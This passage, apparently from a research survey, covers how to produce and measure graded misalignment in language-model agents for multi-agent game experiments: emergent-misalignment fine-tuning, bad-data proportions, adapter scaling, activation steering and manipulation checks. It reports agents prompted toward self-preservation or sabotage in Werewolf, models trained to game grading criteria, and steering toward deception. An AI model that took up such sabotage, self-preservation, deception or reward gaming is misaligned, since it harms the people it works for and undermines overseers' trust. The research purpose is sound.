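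Another method adds a random error of at most κ to the reward. The error has to stay the same each time the agent takes the same action in the same situation. If the experimenter instead draws a new error with an average of zero at every step, the errors cancel out over time, so the agent learns more slowly but is still learning the right objective.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a common scale for all these methods. It rescales the intended and actual rewards to the same average and size, then converts the distance between them into a score from 0 (opposite preferences) to 1 (identical preferences). The score depends on the game as well as the agent. On the version of the measure used in the paper's experiments, a selfish agent in the donation game whose developers wanted it to maximise the pair's total has an alignment of 0.57 at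 r = 0.1, 0.42 at r = 0.5 and 0.30 at r = 0.95. An experimenter who holds α constant while changing r therefore also changes alignment on this scale. The design has to hold either α or measured alignment constant, and the report should say which.

### What a small error costs a single agent

For one agent acting alone, a small error in the reward can do only limited damage. Suppose the agent's reward differs from the true one by at most κ at every step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is below 1. For any fixed policy, the total reward under the two versions differs by at most

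κ + γκ + γ²κ + … = κ/(1 − γ).

Now compare the policy that is best for the true reward with the one that is best for the wrong reward. The wrong reward can understate the first policy by κ/(1 − γ) and overstate the second by the same amount. The agent prefers the second policy, so the second can be worse by at most the sum of the two errors:

loss ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent loses at most 2% of it. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves a version of this bound with an extra term for imperfect optimisation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) has a similar result, in which the loss shrinks to zero as the two reward functions become more alike.

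The bound is compatible with Marklund and colleagues' argument that capable agents with an approximate objective can cause catastrophe. It applies only if the objective's error is small in every situation the agent could reach, including ones the designer never considered. Their model covers objectives that are badly wrong in some of those situations.

The bound also limits only the loss of reward, so the agent's behaviour can still change completely. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another rises from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, the best attainable reward hardly changes, but the agent switches actions. The switch matters little to an agent on its own, but it matters a great deal to other agents affected by its choice.

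### Why groups have no such guarantee

In the example game, cooperation is barely worthwhile. The second column shows the true payoffs, and the third shows the payoffs both agents try to maximise, which differ from the true ones by at most 0.01.

| Outcome | True payoff to you | Payoff in your objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 0.99 | 1.00 |
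| You cooperate, the other defects | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Both defect | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the true payoffs, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and both earn 1. An error of 0.01 in the payoffs is enough to make each agent prefer to defect whatever the other does, so both earn 0.

The single-agent bound still holds for each agent. If one agent defects, the other loses only 0.01 by defecting too. But that second defection lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.99, and the bound does not include harm to others.

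*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) treats this problem in general. If every payoff is wrong by at most ε, an equilibrium of the game with those errors is an approximate equilibrium of the true game, in which no player could gain more than 2ε by changing only its own move. However, it may be far from any exact equilibrium of the true game. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, however small the players' mistakes, there is a game in which exact equilibria give every player its best possible payoff and an approximate equilibrium gives them almost the worst.

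In games with several equilibria, two agents may do well if both adopt one standard and badly if both adopt another, with neither able to gain by switching alone. A small error early in learning can determine which standard they adopt.

Sourbut and colleagues show that in games where every approximate equilibrium lies close to an exact one, the lost welfare is at most proportional to that distance. Whether a small misalignment has a small effect therefore depends on the game's structure, which is a reason to expect alignment and structure to interact.

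Sudden collapse may also be uncommon. Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games at each setting and found that average welfare rose with alignment. But an average can rise smoothly even if welfare jumps in individual games, so experimenters should also plot each game's results.

### Written objectives and personas

Language-model agents usually have no explicit reward to edit, so experimenters write the objective into the prompt. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used an unusually fine scale of 56 profiles from people who had completed a standard test of social value orientation. Each prompt listed one person's six choices about dividing points with a stranger and the angle and category calculated from them, then told the model either to act accordingly or to predict how that person would act.

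Eight models then played the centipede game, in which two players alternate between turns and each can either take 75% of a growing pot, ending the game, or pass. Higher angles generally made the models less likely to take. But on the last turn of one version, where passing left both players with nothing, prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely, as concern for the other player implies. The models therefore seem to have responded to the payoffs and not just associated "prosocial" with passing.

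The scale is still poorly calibrated. In the version of the game that could end with nothing, only two of the eight models matched human behaviour more closely than a coin toss at each turn would. Without a profile, GPT-5.4 gave selfish answers to the orientation test when choosing for itself and prosocial ones when predicting a participant's choices. Reversing the order of the options also shifted some models' scores. An angle of 40° in a prompt is therefore an instruction, not a measurement of the agent's objective. Some persona instructions also backfire, so experimenters should plot behaviour against the instructed angle for each model separately.

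### Three objectives in Werewolf

Fauchard and colleagues also used written objectives, but only three. In their Werewolf games, one player's objective was to help its team win, to survive regardless of who won, or to make its own team lose. They tested four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini) in four roles, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. Each night, the Seer learns one player's role, the Doctor protects one player, and the werewolves choose a victim. Ordinary villagers have no special powers.

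Self-preservation lowered the village's win rate by 13.75 points on average, but the effect varied by role. In every model, the win rate fell most when the self-preserving player was the Doctor, which accounts for the 37-point fall. Self-preserving Doctors protected themselves 70% of the time instead of 15% with Gemma, and 38% instead of 6% with Qwen. Self-preserving players also revealed less about their roles. Neither behavior significantly improved their own chances of survival.

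Sabotage did more damage than self-preservation. It significantly lowered the village's win rate in every model, whichever village role the saboteur held, and by up to 57 points when the saboteur was the Seer. A Seer can gain the others' trust with accurate reports and then use that trust to accuse innocent players. For the Doctor, sabotage was not much worse than self-preservation, perhaps because a Doctor who protects only itself already leaves everyone else unprotected.

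The table shows in how many of the four models the village's win rate differed significantly from the baseline.

| Role of the altered player | Own survival | Own team's defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 0 | 4 |
| Seer | 0 | 4 |
| Doctor | 1 (Qwen) | 4 |
| Werewolf | 2 (Gemma, Qwen) | 1 (GPT-5 mini) |

The zeros are weak evidence that self-preservation is harmless. With 30 games per setting, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 12 points, so the experiment would usually miss a real fall of 14 points. Detecting a fall of that size 80% of the time would take roughly 190 games per setting. For the Doctor, the win rate fell in all four models, with p-values of 0.069 in three of them and 0.008 in the fourth. Together, the four results are much more convincing than the one significant result alone. For an ordinary villager, the p-values ranged from 0.115 to 1, so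 any effect remains uncertain.

The design also made the altered player somewhat more influential than normal, because the werewolves could not kill it on the first night. The other players barely noticed the change. When the researchers asked whether anyone was pursuing an objective that did not fit their role, they answered "no" more than 90% of the time.

The three objectives are ordered categories. Sabotage is further from the village's goal than self-preservation is, but nobody knows how much further, so it makes no sense to number them 0, 1 and 2 and report an effect per unit of misalignment. The spacing also depends on the role. A werewolf can survive to the end only if its team wins, so its survival objective is close to its original one. Analysts should treat the objectives as separate levels and report each comparison. An experimenter could get closer to a numerical scale by writing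 a relative weight into the prompt, such as "value a teammate's survival half as much as your own", and then testing whether agents act on it.

### The share of misaligned agents

In a group, the experimenter can change how misaligned each agent is or how many agents are misaligned. These should be separate factors, because the group's average alignment does not determine how many agents help. For example, a group of ten agents that all have α = 0.9 has the same average as a group in which nine have α = 1 and one has α = 0. In a donation game, everyone in the first group helps when r = 0.5, but nobody does when r = 0.95. In the second group, nine of the ten agents help at both values of r.

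Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, varied the number of misaligned agents. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly met in pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, earning points when they made the same choice as their partner. Magistrali and Shani then replaced some of the copies with agents that always chose to dismiss. The remaining honest agents dismissed the alert with an average probability of 0.61 when two copies were replaced, 0.66 when four were, and 0.68 when five were. The researchers had predicted all three figures to within 0.01, using only records of how honest agents responded to one another before any were replaced. Other populations may respond less gradually, since groups can shift abruptly from one stable state to another.

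The effect of the share of misaligned agents also depends on the outcome measured. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), when up to 10% of a population was stubborn, its average opinion moved by at most 0.15. Yet the proportion of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for one model and from 100% to zero for another.

Fauchard and colleagues changed the objective and kept the share of misaligned agents at one player in eight, while Magistrali and Shani changed the share and kept the behaviour fixed. An experiment that crosses share with degree of misalignment needs only one baseline, in which every agent is faithful, because degree has no meaning when no agent is misaligned. Three non-zero shares and three degrees therefore make nine cells plus the baseline. The experimenter also has to decide which agents to alter when the group has specialised roles. One selfish Doctor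 and one selfish villager are the same share of the population but do different amounts of damage, so the design should either assign misalignment to roles at random or make role a separate factor.

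## Grading alignment through fine-tuning and activation steering

Experimenters can prompt a model to care less about other players, but the model may not comply. Those who can change the model itself can use fine-tuning or activation steering, which are more direct. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which permanently changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Activation steering alters the model's internal activity while it writes each reply, without changing the weights.

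### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Experimenters can use this to make a misaligned agent with little training. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained copies of a small model (3 billion parameters) on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports recommendations. Each run took fewer than 400 training steps, and the models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time.

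Like most such studies, this one used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns an update ΔW built from two thin matrices. These matrices contain far fewer numbers than the model, so the finished update, called an adapter, is a small file that experimenters can add to the model or remove.

Experimenters can produce intermediate levels of misalignment by varying the proportion of bad training examples, the number of training steps or the strength of the adapter. They can also mix the weights of an aligned and a misaligned model.

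### The proportion of bad examples

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the best-known test of how the proportion of bad training data affects alignment, varied that proportion in a training set of 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had this effect only at 75%. An internal feature associated with the speech of morally dubious characters became more active at 5% bad data, when the measured misalignment was still zero.

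Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data. With 1% bad examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25% lower on an honesty test than the original model, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 8% lower. They also report that Qwen needed only 2% bad data to show clear misalignment on a separate deception test, while Llama needed about 30%. The Llama threshold is doubtful because its deception rate did not rise steadily. The rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 26.0% with 10%, 23.5% with 20%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The test has about 180 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two of these rates is nearly 5 percentage points, and chance alone could produce the peak at 30% bad data.

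The dose also depends on more than the number of bad examples. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model trained on a mixture that was about half bad gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Deleting half of the bad examples lowered this only to 26.3%, while rewriting the same examples with good answers lowered it to 14.1%. An experimenter who varies the proportion of bad examples should therefore replace bad answers with good ones instead of deleting them, which also keeps the amount of training the same at every level.

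More bad data can even produce less misalignment. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. In the bad examples, a system prompt asked an assistant to game the criterion for grading its work, and the assistant did so. After training on bad examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about the same as before training. When only 20% of the examples were bad and the rest were normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt hardly changed.

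Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example is bad, the data can't separate the effect of the task from that of the prompt. Adding normal answers with different prompts provides a contrast, so the model learns to associate bad behaviour with the prompt. Experimenters can avoid this by using the same prompts for good and bad examples. They should also measure misalignment under the prompts that the simulation will use.

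### Training steps and adapter strength

Saving copies of the model throughout one fine-tuning run can provide many levels of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment mostly grew logarithmically as the training loss fell (the loss measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers). The trend fluctuated, and in some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, so later copies would add few new levels. Different learning-rate schedules made no meaningful difference to misalignment at similar losses. Loss is therefore a better guide than step count for choosing which copies to keep.

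Fine-tuning can remove misalignment as quickly as it causes it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 steps of training on correct code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training, the copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Two models with similar broad scores can still differ in the behaviour that caused the misalignment, so an experimenter should not mix alignment levels from a misaligning run with levels from a realigning one.

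Adapter strength needs no extra training at all. The experimenter sets the weights to

W′ = W₀ + λΔW,

where λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 the fully fine-tuned one. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) tested ten values of λ this way, though for answering questions about oil wells and not for alignment. Interpolating between the original model and the fine-tuned one gives the same result, because (1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + ΔW) = W₀ + λΔW.

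In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) measured how misalignment fades as an adapter gets weaker. They mixed a misaligned adapter with a harmless one of matched size, lowering the weight on the first as they raised the weight on the second. The table shows how much of the original broad misalignment remained.

| Weight on the misaligned adapter | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
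|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 62% | 51% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 45% | 30% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

At a weight of 0.5, an adapter produces almost no broad misalignment, so an experimenter who tested only 0, 0.5 and 1 might conclude that misalignment appears suddenly. Most of the tested weights should lie between 0.6 and 1. The useful range varies, though, and adapters trained on risky financial advice kept their effect at lower weights.

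The narrow behaviour faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. With the adapter at a weight of 0.6, the Qwen model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Weakening an adapter therefore changes the kind of misalignment as well as the amount, which is a reason to score behaviours separately, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does.

Interpolation is less reliable between models that have diverged far from each other. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) found that mathematical accuracy changed smoothly between a small model and its fine-tuned versions. But the intermediate models between Qwen2.5 and its extensively retrained coding version did worse than both. In a simulation, researchers could easily mistake that loss of ability for a change in alignment.

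Experimenters can also mix the models' outputs. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) runs an aligned model and a reference model side by side, which requires keeping both in memory, and uses a parameter to set how much each contributes to choosing the next word. *Fusian* (2026) instead saves several adapters during fine-tuning and trains a small network to mix them so that the model shows a personality trait at the requested intensity.

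### Gradual or abrupt?

These results suggest a gradual change that starts slowly and is steep in the middle. The adapter weights and the internal feature that rises at 5% both fit this pattern. But the steep part comes at different doses for different models and kinds of data, so a threshold found in one experiment does not reliably predict the threshold in another.

Some apparent jumps in misalignment also come from how researchers count it. Usually another language model scores each answer, and the misalignment rate is the percentage of answers below a cut-off. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) counts a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100. If every answer's score fell from 90 to 40, the misalignment rate would stay at zero, and a further drop to 29 would take it to 100%. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment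 via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cut-off between 50 and 90 changed the measured rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning. Experimenters should plot average scores beside the rates. Rates of a few percent may mean little, because harmless training data about unusual preferences produced rates of about 5% in *Position* (2026).

A misalignment rate also differs from an altruism weight. A model that gives malicious answers 30% of the time may behave more like a group in which three agents in ten are malicious and the rest are faithful than like one agent that values other players 30% less. Emergent misalignment is therefore a poor way to study agents that consistently give their own payoff slightly too much weight.

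### Fine-tuning on a utility function

For that purpose, experimenters can derive the training examples from an explicit utility function. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with two types of agent from economics. *Homo economicus* maximises its own expected payoff. *Homo moralis* also gives some weight, κ, to what would happen if everyone acted as it does:

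u = (1 − κ)·(own expected payoff) + κ·(own payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

With κ = 0, the agent is *homo economicus*. In the donation game, helping lowers the agent's payoff by c whatever the other player does. But if both players use the same strategy, helping raises it by b − c. The agent therefore helps when κ(b − c) exceeds (1 − κ)c, which simplifies to κ > c/b. The altruism weight α has the same threshold, so the two scales are interchangeable in the donation game.

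In other games, κ and α have different thresholds. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent needs a κ above 0.5 to cooperate if it is sure its partner will cooperate, and above 0.33 if it is sure its partner will defect. The corresponding thresholds for α were 0.67 and 0.25.

Lu and colleagues generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas for each type of agent, in which one player moves first. They calculated the best strategy for κ = 0 or κ = 0.5, assuming that the other player cooperated as often as people do in experiments, and wrote out the reasoning. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these answers and tested it on separate games.

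Fine-tuning had a large effect. After a partner had cooperated, the original GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time and hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs. The self-interested version never cooperated in that position. The moral version cooperated 89% of the time, but this fell to 32% in the game where betrayal was most rewarding. Prompting the original model to be selfish or moral worked less well. It cooperated often under both prompts and reacted little to the payoffs. The fine-tuned agents also set different prices in a simulated market, which was not part of their training.

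However, the agents' κ did not match the values they had been trained on. Lu and colleagues estimated κ from the agents' choices and got 0.17 for the self-interested agent and 0.41 for the moral one, a gap of 0.23 instead of the intended 0.5. Both agents also disliked earning more than their partner, which the training examples did not call for. The self-interested agent always cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting would have earned it more given what it said it expected. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best move.

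The experimenter knows the κ used in training but still has to measure its effect on the agent's behavior. Lu and colleagues trained agents with only two values of κ, so it is not yet known whether values between those two would produce agents whose behavior also falls in between.

### How activation steering works

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations, so adding a vector in that direction to the activations can strengthen a trait without changing the prompt or weights. Sun and Zhang (2026) used this method in *Persona Vectors in Games* to vary altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a 28-layer model.

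1. **Collect contrasting responses.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker. Sun and Zhang combined each dilemma with five instructions to respond altruistically and five to respond non-altruistically.
2. **Filter them.** GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of each response from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other response scored below 50.
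3. **Record the activations.** They ran the responses through Qwen and averaged the activations at each layer over all the words in a response.
4. **Take the difference.** Subtracting the non-altruistic activations from the altruistic ones, and averaging over the pairs, gave a vector x for each layer. They used the one for layer 20.
5. **Add it during the game.** Whenever the model wrote a reply, they changed the activations a at that layer to

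ã = a + βx.

The steering coefficient β sets the size of the shift in the model's activations. At β = 1, the shift equals the average difference between altruistic and non-altruistic responses, and at β = 3 it is three times as large. A negative β pushes the model away from altruism.

### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang tested the steered model in six games. In the Dictator game, it divided $100 with a player who had no say. In the Ultimatum game, the other player could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the Trust game, any money the model sent was tripled, and the other player could then return some. In the Apology game, the model said how much it would pay someone it had caused to lose $100. The other two games were a prisoner's dilemma and a game about overfishing a shared lake.

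Positive steering made the model more generous. Its average gift in the Dictator game rose from $15 at β = 0 to $55 at β = 3, and offers in the Ultimatum and Apology games rose too. Altruism ratings increased most between β = 0 and β = 3.

Negative steering had a much weaker effect. The model became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but below that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite direction to altruism. The unsteered model was also already fairly selfish, and instructions to be selfish hardly changed its ratings, so negative steering had little room to make it more selfish.

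At large positive or negative values of β, the model was less coherent. Its replies became repetitive, its choices stopped matching its reasoning, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Strong positive steering also made its language grandiose. Sun and Zhang therefore focused on values between −3 and 3.

The model's stated motives changed along with its choices, but not always to the same degree. In the Dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at β = −3 and 0.02 times at β = 3. In the Apology game, altruism ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the payment rose by only half. In a Trust game with a partner who had betrayed it before, steering with a separate forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but send less money, typically about $30, which it described as a cautious way to rebuild confidence. An experimenter who graded agents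 by their statements would get the direction of the effect wrong in that game.

Sun and Zhang also made vectors for what the model expects from others. These changed its predictions about the other player more than the original altruism vector did. Varying altruism and expectations separately would be useful, but the vectors overlap, so steering one may shift the other.

The study covers one fairly small model in one-shot games, and GPT-4.1-mini rated both the responses used to build the vectors and the results. β also doesn't translate directly into α. In the Dictator game, an agent would give nothing if α were below 1 and everything if it were above 1, so no α predicts a gift of $55. To express β in terms of α, an experimenter could have the steered agents play donation games with different cost-benefit ratios and find the ratio at which they stop helping.

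Other experiments confirm that stronger steering is not always more effective. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including deception and manipulation. As the steering coefficient increased from 1 to 20, expression of the trait generally rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Misaligned behaviours peaked at lower coefficients than simple personas such as a pirate. Steering can also reduce misalignment. By steering individual internal features, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought emergently misaligned models back almost to normal.

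### Honest impostors in Among Us

Steering some of the agents can change the outcome for a whole group. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used Among Us, a game in which two impostors hide among a crew and normally lie to win. They took an honesty vector from unrelated scenarios about admitting mistakes and applied it only to the impostors, all played by Llama 3.3 70B. The crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with one method and to 80% with another. The rules and the crew's steering stayed the same.

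Both methods act only on words whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves those activations to a fixed target on the honest side, while the other reflects them across the boundary, so activations further on the dishonest side move further. The fixed-target method produced the 95%, but honesty steering with it also reduced Llama's general ability. Some of the crew's extra wins may therefore have come from impostors being worse players as well as more honest. The reflecting method preserved ability better, so its 80% is the safer estimate of honesty's effect.

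But if the designers wanted impostors that play to win, honest impostors follow that objective less faithfully, even if most people would call them better aligned.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Usable levels | Does more dose mean more effect? | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of bad examples | One training run per level | Limited by budget | Usually, but distinctive prompts can reverse it | High, since real training data can contain errors |
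| Training steps | One run with many saved copies | Many early on, fewer once the loss levels off | Mostly, with fluctuations | High, since each copy is an ordinary trained model |
| Adapter strength | One run | Any number, mostly at high strength | Yes in Zhou and Rodolà's mixtures | Moderate, since nobody trained the intermediate models |
| Utility-based examples | One run per value of κ | Two tested so far | Unknown between those values | Moderate, with clear preferences but artificial examples |
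| Activation steering | No training, but several hundred responses | Several between β = 0 and about 3 | Usually within that range, not for negative β | Low, since large shifts may create states that training would not |

Fine-tuning small models takes relatively little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal*, one fine-tuning run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. At that rate, ten levels with five runs each would take 17 to 63 hours. Scaling one adapter takes much less compute, but all its levels then share a training seed, so the experiment cannot measure variation between training runs.

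The choice of method can also depend on access to the model. Steering and adapter scaling require a model whose internals the experimenter can change, which rules out most closed models. Some closed models can still be fine-tuned, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-4o through OpenAI's service.

For games with numerical payoffs, utility-based examples are the best starting point because κ has a definite meaning in the game. An experimenter could train an adapter on these examples and vary its strength to get more levels of alignment, measuring κ at each level instead of assuming that it rises evenly. Repeating a few cells with steered agents would help show whether the result depends on how the agents were made misaligned. It does if alignment's share of the variance changes a lot when the measured range of κ is the same.

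## Checking that alignment changed and nothing else did

A steering coefficient of 2, a training set with 25% bad examples and the word "prosocial" in a prompt describe what the experimenter did to an agent, not how much the agent's behaviour changed. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) prompted five players with social value orientations from −15° to 60°. The −15° player spent 3 blocks of time per round on the group's shared system and the 60° player spent 7, but the effect was less clear among the higher angles. Equal steps in the prompt may produce unequal changes in behaviour, or no change.

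Each level therefore needs a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change. Experimenters can then plot outcomes against measured alignment instead of the level they assigned.

### Why the check needs its own task

Measuring alignment by how often agents help in the game confounds alignment with the game's structure. Suppose every agent has α = 0.6, and half of them play a donation game with r = 0.5 while the rest play one with r = 0.7. The first half always help and the second half never do. A researcher who scores fidelity by the rate of helping would give the first group 1 and the second group 0, and would find that fidelity explains 100% of the variance in helping, even though the agents are identical and all of the variance comes from the difference in r.

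The same circularity can arise when researchers score what agents write during a game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classified 360 samples of reasoning as prosocial, individualistic or competitive. The same models reasoned more prosocially as workers or peasants than as the boss or king. Anyone who used these scores to measure alignment would mistake an effect of the role for an effect of alignment.

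Good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about an agent's objectives. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the user's least preferred option. Conversely, an agent with the right reward may behave badly because it learned poorly.

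The check should give every agent the same tasks, and those tasks should not be part of the game under study. In an experiment on donation games, for example, finding the cost at which an agent stops donating is not a separate check.

### Distances between reward functions

Reinforcement learners have an explicit reward, which the experimenter can compare with the intended one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the agent's preferences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that stays the same under three changes that don't affect which policy is best:

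- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding the same constant to every reward
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from state s to state s′. Here Φ can be any score for states, such as closeness to a goal, and γ is the discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for approaching the goal and loses it again by moving away.

EPIC removes the shaping from both rewards and calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of situations. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

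The EPIC distance depends on the situations used to compute it. In a one-shot donation game, if the other player's move is treated as part of the situation, the agent controls only the αb − c it gains by helping, and EPIC removes everything else. The remaining reward correlates perfectly with the intended reward (α = 1) if α is above r, and perfectly negatively if α is below r. The distance is therefore 0 for every agent that helps and 1 for every agent that refuses, so it only shows whether the agent helps. Using a fixed reference set of games avoids this. Over donation games with r spread evenly from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.05 for α = 0.9, 0.50 for α = 0.5 and 0.87 for α = 0, whichever game the agent goes on to play.

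*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that also stay the same when a reward is spread differently over the possible results of an action without changing its average. An agent that maximises its average reward is indifferent between 5 points for certain and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

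STARC distances, unlike EPIC distances, depend on how actions lead to new states. Changing the rules of a game can therefore change an agent's STARC score even if its reward stays the same, so this measure also needs one reference environment for all cells. Estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped reward whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original reward. The estimates put their four test rewards in the expected order, so such estimates may be good enough to rank alignment levels but not to measure how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues leave multi-agent settings to future work.

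### Choices about dividing points

Language models have no explicit reward to compare, so experimenters have to infer one from choices. The standard test of social value orientation offers nine options in each of its six items, and the score is the angle

arctan((average for the other − 50)/(average for oneself − 50)).

On this scale, a gap of ten degrees between two levels may reflect only how the agents chose between options they valued equally or almost equally. In one item, every option gives the chooser 85 points, so a purely selfish agent has no reason to prefer any of them and can score anywhere from −8° to 8°. In another, every option adds up to about 150 points, so an agent that maximises the total is almost indifferent and can score from 37° to 53°.

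The score may also fail to predict behaviour elsewhere. Saponara and colleagues found no relation, on average, between the models' own scores and how they played the centipede game without a profile. Since the order of the options also shifted some scores, an experimenter should present every item in both orders and average the results. Adding items that vary how much an agent gives up for each point the other player gains would help locate the α at which the agent switches.

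### Disagreement between goals

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment across a whole group. The measure starts from the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. Each pair's score is the degree of conflict (0 to 1) multiplied by the geometric mean of how much the two agents care about the issue, and the group's score is the average over all pairs.

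In their shopping example, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system have nearly compatible goals for groceries, with a conflict of 0.1 between each pair. With importance weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying while the recommender maximises the value of the basket. The conflict between them is 0.9 and the score is 0.42. The average score for the two areas is 0.26. In a large population with k equally common and mutually exclusive goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k.

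This score measures how much agents disagree with each other, not how closely they follow what developers intended. Suppose some of a group of ten agents have the intended goal, the rest share one incompatible goal, and each agent cares fully about its goal. With one misaligned agent, 9 of the 45 pairs conflict, so the score is 0.2. It rises to 0.56 with five misaligned agents, falls back to 0.2 with nine, and is zero with ten because they all share the same goal. The score can describe a group's composition, but the experimenter still needs to measure each agent against the intended goal. The score also treats goals as fixed and doesn't account for differences in power, so a king's disagreement with a peasant counts the same as a disagreement between two peasants.

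### Ability, coherence and length

An agent that has become less capable can look misaligned. If it misreads the payoffs, it may defect without being selfish. If the program records unreadable replies as refusals, measured cooperation will fall even when the agent has only become incoherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies scored 49 for coherence and prompted replies scored about 88.

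Plausible play doesn't prove that an agent understood the game. Of the eight models that Saponara and colleagues tested on the rules of the centipede game, three had a success rate below 23%, while most of the others exceeded 97%. Yet one of those three, GPT-5.4 Mini, once it was given a profile, came closest to human play in one version of the game.

Response length has already misled researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. Misalignment spread to unrelated questions in the first phase, as expected. It then fell sharply after about 40 safe examples and stayed low even when the risky training resumed, which looked like fast and lasting realignment.

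But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could make a realigned model misaligned again. They tested only one model and didn't establish why length mattered. Forty long answers may have more effect than 40 short ones simply because they contain more text to learn from. The rapid realignment of GPT-4o reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* should be checked in the same way.

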